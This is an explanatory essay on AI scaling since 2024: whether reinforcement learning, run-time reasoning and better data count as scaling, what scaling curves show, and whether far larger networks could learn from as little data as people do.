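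## Whether progress since 2024 comes from the same kind of scale

OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their scaling laws to pretraining. Since 2024, developers have made much of their progress in other ways. They train pretrained models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. They also let models reason at length before answering, and they choose and produce training text more carefully. People call all of this scaling, so they can agree on the facts but disagree about whether scaling has stalled.

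### Three things called scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, distinguishes three meanings of the word:

- the scaling law itself, as fitted to loss
- the yearly growth in the compute that developers spend on pretraining a leading model
- the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute

Ord thinks the scaling law may well still hold, with no kink in the curve. But he estimates that yearly growth for leading models has fallen from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thinks each tenfold increase now brings less, possibly because developers have used all the books and have only text like Reddit comments left to add. He thinks these two changes together mean that pretraining drives progress about half as strongly as it did before GPT-4.

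"Scaling has stalled" can describe slower progress or disappointed users even while the scaling law holds. If compute grows threefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years instead of one, so progress from pretraining slows down even if each tenfold increase still helps as much as the law predicts. A larger model can also match the predicted loss and still disappoint its users, because the refitted formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower total loss by less than 3 percent, which they may not notice.

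### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after pretraining it with about ten times GPT-4's compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as explaining that no single cluster of machines was large enough, so the company had to spread the training over several. Customers paid 15 times as much per input token as for the earlier GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token.

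Many users were unimpressed by GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow recalls that it did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much, and that OpenAI announced a month and a half after releasing GPT-4.5 that it would phase the model out. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, says the release seemed to confirm headlines from the previous autumn that scaling was dead.

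tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short by fitting a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above the trend for its compute. On this account, it disappointed people because they compared it with the many improved models released since GPT-4 rather than with GPT-4 itself. They may also have expected too much of a tenfold increase in compute, since OpenAI had used about a hundred times more for each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4. The analysis covers only benchmark scores. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss, so outsiders can't check whether it fell on the company's scaling curve.

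GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the series. Until about September 2024, most developers had used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for all later training. New methods for training models to reason then made later training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a company could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training.

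OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Chips were also scarce. Another hundredfold step from GPT-4 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve customers. He didn't expect a run of that size until 2027. These explanations concern the growth of pretraining compute, which can slow because chips are scarce or something else is cheaper, even while the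 scaling law still holds.

### What the index can attribute to size

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. In a separate analysis, it puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

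The timing suggests that reasoning and reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but comparing reasoning models with other models somewhat overstates the effect. The non-reasoning models that set records date from between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was. After that, the leading developers put most of their effort into reasoning models. Comparisons between particular models are more informative.

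| From | To | Gain in points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (115.4) | Llama 3.1 405B (129.0) | 13.6 | About 51 times the parameters, with about as much text |
| GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-4.5 (137.6) | 11.4 | About ten times the pretraining compute, and two years of better methods |
| GPT-4 (126.2) | o3 (147.1) | 20.9 | Less than three times the extra training compute; reinforcement learning, long reasoning and two years of better methods |
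| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | Further training of the same pretrained network, and long reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 (137.6) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 12.4 | Probably less training compute; more reinforcement learning and long reasoning |

Meta released the Llama 3.1 models on the same day, and they differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much pretraining compute alone raises scores. The gain was 13.6 points for 51 times the compute, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, three times the compute would add about 4 points, but OpenAI's o3 gained 21 points over GPT-4 with roughly that increase. The rate is uncertain because Epoch's range for the smallest Llama model runs from 104 to 121, but even doubling it would leave most of o3's gain unexplained. GPT-4.5 scored higher than this rate predicts, as expected after two years of better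 methods.

The DeepSeek pair comes closest to isolating the effect of the new methods, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained network as V3. On the Llama slope, R1's gain of 6.6 points would have required nearly seven times the pretraining compute, which is in the same range as Epoch's estimate of tenfold. But R1 also writes out far more reasoning before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its training from that of the extra computation at run time.

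Much less information is available for 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI lists as known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For the closed models that have led the index in 2026, there are only guesses, not comparable public estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers use, but we can't tell from a company's total how much went into any one model. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it did.

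Benchmark scores can't supply the missing information either. Epoch AI has a statistical method for dividing progress between more compute and better software, but it requires figures for how much compute each model used, and some of those figures are inferred from performance. Epoch AI derived its estimate for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so using that estimate to show that compute explains the scores would be circular. The evidence up to 2025 supports the claim that most of the acceleration came from something other than larger training runs, but nobody outside the companies can say how the rise from 150 to 166 points divides between larger networks and better methods.

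### Curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The share has since grown quickly, and OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much compute for this training as o1, released a few months earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 processor-hours to look for a scaling law for reinforcement learning.

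They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could mark. Every hundred training steps, they measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues predicted a ceiling of 0.645 from the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65 as the run continued to 100,000 hours. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when fitted only from 5,000 hours onwards.

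Far above C_mid, the S-curve turns into a power law. The distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^−B, much as the reducible loss shrinks with compute in pretraining, but the exponents are very different. With B at 1.70, the value for the large run, a model makes 2 percent of its total gain by a tenth of C_mid, half by C_mid, and 98 percent by ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase then adds almost nothing. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the pretraining compute still leaves about two thirds of the reducible loss, so the gains are small but continue over a much longer range.

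The limits also mean different things. No model can get below the irreducible loss, but the ceiling A depends on the model and the training recipe, so developers can raise it. When Khatri and colleagues increased the numerical precision of the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A much larger model had a higher ceiling still, and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the small model's reinforcement-learning compute. Many other changes to the recipe altered only how fast the model approached the ceiling. A flat curve therefore means that one recipe is nearly exhausted, but the problems may still be solvable.

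Unlike loss, a pass rate directly measures something people want. But it applies to one collection of problems, and an easier collection would give a higher ceiling.

Other researchers have found different curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. With nearly twice the compute, results for a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those for a model trained on mathematics and code bent towards a ceiling. Meta has reported straight-line gains in scores on training tasks for its model Muse Spark. Such gains must eventually level off, because no pass rate can exceed 100 percent, but a short run often can't show when. Forecasts were also less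 reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast partly because the learner produces its own data. A pretraining corpus doesn't change as the model improves, but an agent that gets better at a game reaches new situations. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with two video games, Starpilot and Craftax (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). The agents' average score did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, so the researchers used Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. In each match, two agents played the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score won.

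Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough on the usual Elo scale for the new agent to beat the old one about four times in five. The fit predicted performance with up to a hundred times more compute. But in Craftax the best model size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues connect this to the known problem of learning one skill interfering with learning others, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement-learning task. The machine-learning blogger Beren notes that reinforcement learning still has no publicly accepted law comparable to Chinchilla's.

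### New abilities or better use of old ones

A rising pass rate can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already sometimes solve. To distinguish the two, Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. Usually, and especially in mathematics, the trained models were more likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the model rarely succeeded before reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

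Cheng and colleagues also sorted one model's solutions by strategy. After training, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original model. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that a model uses in 5 percent of its answers has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 of them. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training can widen or narrow the range of problems solved just by changing how often the model uses each strategy it already has.

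If reinforcement learning mostly works this way, its gains depend on what the network already learned in pretraining. This would explain why Khatri and colleagues' larger model reached a higher ceiling. It also fits a remark tmychow quotes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers scaled models up because smaller ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback to work on them. However, Cheng and colleagues trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters for a few hundred steps. Much longer training of much larger models may well teach strategies that pretraining did not.

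### Curves for run-time compute

Run-time compute is what a model uses while answering. The simplest way to spend more of it is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10 percent with ten attempts, 63 percent with a hundred, and nearly 100 percent with a thousand. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, this is also an S-curve. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay.

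Many tasks have no right answer, only better and worse ones. For these, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings and points out that taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one player submits the best of ten answers and another submits a single answer, all from the same model. Each of the 11 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins ten times out of 11, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. This holds however good or bad the model is. Comparing a model that reasons step by step with this rate shows whether its reasoning uses compute better than independent attempts would. A straight line in Elo can still be misleading, because the best of a thousand answers may be only slightly better than the best of a hundred and still win ten times out of 11.

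Unlike training, run-time compute does not permanently improve the network, and the user has to pay for it again with every question. It also makes the record of progress harder to interpret, because a model's score can rise without any change in its training compute. As tmychow points out, a larger pretrained model that needs fewer reasoning tokens may eventually produce the same answer more cheaply.

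### Two readings of the same progress

Supporters of the scaling hypothesis think the years since 2024 have gone much as it predicts. Developers trained large uniform networks on more kinds of task with a simple reward and gave them more computing time to work out each answer, without building separate modules for mathematics or programming. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in large ones, and they cite Sutton's bitter lesson. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that only a few things matter, such as compute, the amount and breadth of data, and an objective that can keep scaling.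 He said that pretraining and reinforcement learning both supply such an objective and show the same kind of gains. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that "pre-training isn't dead" and would be worth scaling up again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

The other reading is that the original idea failed and its supporters applied the name to whatever worked next. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, says it became clear in 2024 that training ever larger versions of GPT-3.5 didn't work, and credits the largest advances since then to reasoning and better reinforcement learning. Beren observes that the industry has used "scaling" to mean increasing parameters, then compute, then data and its quality, and finally reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, although only pretraining loss on a fixed corpus has clear scaling laws.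 If every new method that uses a lot of compute counts as scale, no result could disprove the hypothesis.

Sutskever, who had argued for prediction as a route to understanding in 2023, moved some way towards this view. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had liked pretraining because adding compute and data reliably gave a better model, while research might produce nothing. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This is a claim about the value of further scaling, and it doesn't imply that loss has stopped following the predicted curves. All these leaders have money at stake. Altman and Amodei raise enormous sums for compute, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence,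 a younger company with much less compute.

The second reading is right about the word but goes too far about Branwen's hypothesis, which was never only about pretraining. His 2020 essay describes learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences, and some of his evidence came from agents that learned to play video games through reinforcement learning. He could therefore have predicted the success of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task without changing his view. That success does count against the narrower claim that predicting web text is the most efficient way to reach each new ability.

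Longer reasoning at run time fits Sutton's argument better than Branwen's, because Sutton expected general methods of search to win along with learning. Better data fits neither argument very well, because the models still learn from data by a general method, but experts decide what the data should contain. Beren describes an industry that pays people to do difficult tasks and record their thinking, so that developers can train the next models on the results. He thinks better training text accounts for much of what people see as AI progress.

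The strong hypothesis gains the most support if training on some tasks also improves a model on tasks it was not trained for. If each ability needs its own graded exercises, progress looks more like the view Branwen attributed to DeepMind, except that each skill needs its own training programme rather than its own module. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. Mathematics training consistently improved mathematics, but on many other tasks it helped one of their two models and harmed the other, although both had trained on the same problems. Adding code to the training improved coding but did not bring a general gain. Their training sets were narrow, with 48,000 mathematics problems and at most 5,000 coding problems, so they did not test transfer with the variety that Branwen's argument depends on.

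## Whether a larger network could learn from as little data as a person

People learn to talk, read and reason from a tiny fraction of the data used to train a language model, so their sample efficiency (how little data they need to reach a given level of performance) is much higher. The human brain has more connections than any known language model has parameters. A supporter of the scaling hypothesis might therefore expect a large enough network to learn from as little data as a person does. The Chinchilla formula implies that it could not, but in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen (2024) suggests a way that it might.

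### How large the gap is

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. This assumes roughly 16 hours a day for 18 years. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 7,000 times the human figure.

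The ratio depends on what counts as data. Patel thinks including sight and the other senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But he and Branwen point out that blind and deaf people have normal general intelligence, so this extra input can't explain much of the gap. Branwen adds that most of what the senses take in is predictable, as when someone sits in a room staring at a screen.

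People also start with knowledge that an untrained network lacks. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed a video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it, instead of less than two. The essay concludes that much of the apparent gap comes from comparing experienced people with networks that start from nothing.

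Patel replies that evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of a trained model, because the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes and a leading model terabytes. He also notes that training a model in a new skill still requires examples from hundreds of experts, even after pretraining. But a pretrained model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its prompt. The gap in data efficiency between models and people is therefore widest for skills that have to be trained into the parameters.

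Loss is also a problematic measure for comparing people with models. In the guessing experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, even the smallest GPT-2 apparently predicted text better than people did. A person probably couldn't reach Chinchilla's loss however much they read. People need less data than models to reach a given level of reasoning or general competence, but the Chinchilla formula only gives the amount of data a model needs to reach a given loss.

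### What the Chinchilla formula allows

In an infinitely large model, the formula's shortfall from size, A/N^α, would be zero. The model could then match Chinchilla's loss with less data, because its shortfall from data, B/D^β, could be as large as Chinchilla's two shortfalls combined. The number of tokens it would need is

D′ = D × (shortfall from data ÷ both shortfalls)^(1/β)

where D is Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

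| Constants | Shortfall from data, nats | Both shortfalls, nats | Tokens an infinitely large model needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.163 | 0.247 | 0.32 trillion | 4.4 times |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.19 trillion | 7.4 times |

Patel gives a data saving of about ten times because he starts from a model that splits its compute optimally according to the formula. Chinchilla's split is not optimal under the published constants, which imply that it should have used more tokens per parameter. With an optimal split, the saving is (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or 8.5 times with the published constants and 7.1 times with the refitted ones. This depends only on the exponents, so it is the same at every scale.

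Even with the larger saving in the table, the infinitely large model would need over 900 times as many tokens as a person encounters. The refitted formula predicts that it would have a loss of 3.73 nats if it had only 200 million tokens. That is like choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla.

These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it. Those runs used at least 5 billion tokens and models of limited size. The formula also does not cover training on the same text many times, which is what a developer with little data would do.

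### How a network can go from memorising to a rule

A network is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit all its training examples. Traditional statistics suggests that such a network will overfit, which means learning chance details of its examples and doing badly on new ones. But as networks grow, their errors on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

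A common explanation is that a network barely large enough to fit its examples can fit them in very few ways, and may end up with a contorted solution. A much larger network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Regularisation, which means any pressure that keeps a network simple, often removes the rise in the middle when done carefully. One common form is weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step.

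Grokking is an improvement on new examples, sometimes sudden, that can happen long after a network has memorised its training data. Researchers at OpenAI discovered it in small networks learning simple arithmetic. A network soon got every training example right but nearly every new example wrong. When the researchers kept training it for much longer, it sometimes began to get the new examples right too.

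Branwen explains that large parameters make it easier to store individual answers, so weight decay keeps wearing down a memorised solution. A general rule for doing the sums is simpler and therefore easier to maintain. There are also many parameter settings that carry out the rule, so once the network finds one, small changes rarely make it lose the rule.

### Branwen's proposal

Branwen thinks today's language models memorise too well, so training settles on the nearest solution that predicts the data, a mixture of stored facts and shortcuts, and never reaches the more distant solutions that people find. He thinks this could explain why a model can contain more knowledge than any person has and still make mistakes that no similarly knowledgeable person would. Part of his evidence is an analogy with savants who can recite whole books but struggle to explain a proverb. The analogy is only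 suggestive, because these people often have brain injuries that could cause both the strong memory and the difficulty with explaining.

Branwen proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. Developers would remove duplicates and poor text, and keep the rest as varied as possible. They would use strong regularisation and repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate. High rates would throw the network out of its current solution, which is the "catapulting" of the title, and low rates would let it settle into a new one. He expects performance on new text to stagnate for a long time before many general skills appear together. The network would remember few facts, but developers could teach it facts afterwards.

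The new proposal reverses part of his 2020 argument, in which a growing volume of varied data made memorising impractical. The network now has ample room to memorise its small corpus, and the training procedure has to force it to stop doing so. The essay keeps the idea that a large, simple network will find general rules by itself, but size and data are no longer enough without the right kind of training.

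Branwen began the essay in 2024 and published it in June 2026. He rates his confidence in it as "unlikely", so it is best read as a case for running an experiment.

### Whether the formula rules it out

The main objection in the discussion that followed came from Patel's calculation. If even an infinitely large network would cut the data needed only about tenfold, no larger network can close a gap of thousands or millions of times. Branwen replied that Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the best use of compute, with older Transformers, ordinary text and mostly standard settings. Their results therefore give only a loose lower bound on how sample-efficient networks could be under a different kind of training.

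Branwen is right that the formula can't rule out his proposal, but that is no reason to think the proposal would work. Arithmetic has a short, exact rule for a network to find, and ordinary text may have nothing comparable. Goedecke considers this an open question, though he thinks language probably has deep structure because it reflects the world and the way people think. He discusses a paper's argument that language models already grok during ordinary training, based on benchmark scores that rise, fall and then rise sharply while memorisation increases steadily. He is not convinced, because any model that needs some facts before it can generalise might show a similar pattern.

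Another critic argued that a network with well-chosen regularisation can learn general solutions smoothly, without being enormously over-parameterised or overfitting first. Even if this is true, a larger network might still need less data. But the argument weakens the case for treating a long period of apparent failure as a sign that the network will eventually understand.

Branwen concedes that ordinary grokking would require an infeasible amount of compute for a full-sized language model, because it can take hours even on the smallest toy problems. His proposal depends on high learning rates leading to a general solution much sooner.

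### What experiments with little data have found

Muennighoff and colleagues published scaling laws for repeated data in 2023. They found that training on the same text up to four times lowered the loss almost as much as training once on four times as much text, but further repetitions helped less and less.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do when trained on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, repeating the data too many times made the loss on new text rise. This contradicts the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had left out most of the runs that overfitted. Increasing the model's size also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

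The researchers then tuned the weight decay separately for each model size. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount, and the loss now fell smoothly as size increased. Their fit predicted a loss of 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual settings. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, lowered the loss further. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

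Their best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss that the usual recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much data to match. For infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much. That figure is less certain because it comes from fitting curves to the limits of other curves. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from an eight-model ensemble kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement, so the gains didn't require a large final model.

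Kim and colleagues also gave a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent of a single model trained by the standard recipe on 73 billion tokens. They report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But part of the improvement came from smaller batches, and the model had already learned a great deal in pretraining.

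These results support Branwen's view that standard training wastes data and that large networks need much stronger regularisation. But the improvement was smooth, with no sign of a sudden move from memorising to general rules. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell with data at nearly the same exponent for all their recipes. Better training therefore seems to reduce the data needed by a roughly constant factor. Multiplying the 5.17 by the 7.4 from the refitted Chinchilla formula probably counts some of the benefit of size twice, but even that combined factor of 38 would only reduce a gap of 50,000 times to about 1,300.

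Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on small data sets in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. The formula adds separate terms for limited model size and limited data, so it predicts that increasing the data from 100 million to 400 million tokens helps models of every size equally. The researchers trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that larger models benefited more, which confirms that the formula has the wrong form for this kind of training.

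Their replacement formula combines size and data in a single term, based on the theory that networks learn skills in order of frequency. It predicted the results for 400 million tokens from those for smaller amounts with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's form. For an infinitely large model trained on U billion different tokens, it gives

L = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

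So the new formula also implies a limit on what an infinitely large model can learn from a given amount of text. But its minimum loss of 0.306 is far below other estimates, which suggests that it too would fail if extended to much larger amounts of data.

Xu and colleagues also hid random tokens from the model during part of its training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would have scored 50 percent, so this is weak evidence of better understanding.

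Other methods create new training text from existing text. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus. Adding these documents gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. Their corpora were much larger than what a person reads, and their training runs used up to a trillion tokens.

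The yearly BabyLM competition comes closest to a child's situation, since competitors train models on at most about 100 million words. According to Goedecke, nobody has produced a leap in generalisation in its four years. He says a 9-billion-parameter model trained on limited data also showed no great jump. He expects Branwen to say that these models were too small and perhaps not trained for long enough. A network with 100 trillion parameters would be about 11,000 times larger than the 9-billion-parameter model, so these results don't test Branwen's proposal at full size.

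### The experiment that could decide it

Researchers could start with the small test that Branwen suggests, training networks on arithmetic by his method and by the standard one, then comparing them on the hardest 0.1 percent of problems. His method might do worse on average at first, so he would look for whether its errors on the hard problems fall faster with scale, which would show up as a larger exponent. They could then look inside the network to see whether it had learned a real procedure for arithmetic.

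For language, researchers would train networks of increasing size on the same 100 million words, tuning the regularisation for each size. They would repeat this with more text and measure how much data each size needs to reach a given score on unfamiliar problems. If the saving in data levelled off at a factor of ten or even a hundred, size would not explain how people learn from so little data. If the saving kept growing with size, the Chinchilla formula would have been a poor guide to what larger networks can learn from limited data. The researchers should fix the training schedule and stopping point in advance, because otherwise a supporter of the scaling hypothesis could say that a failed run had ended too early.

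The largest run would be expensive mainly because it would go through the same data many times. Goedecke puts its cost at a few tens of billions of dollars, but also gives a figure of $3 billion to $10 billion, which he got from Anthropic's model Claude Fable. By the 6ND rule, one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) takes 8 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of Chinchilla's training. At the processor speed Goedecke assumes and a price of $2 per processor-hour, each pass would cost about $125,000, so $3 billion would pay for about 24,000 passes. In practice it would pay for fewer, because holding such a network in memory during training would take around 20,000 processors, and Branwen expects the method to need many steps that can't run in parallel.
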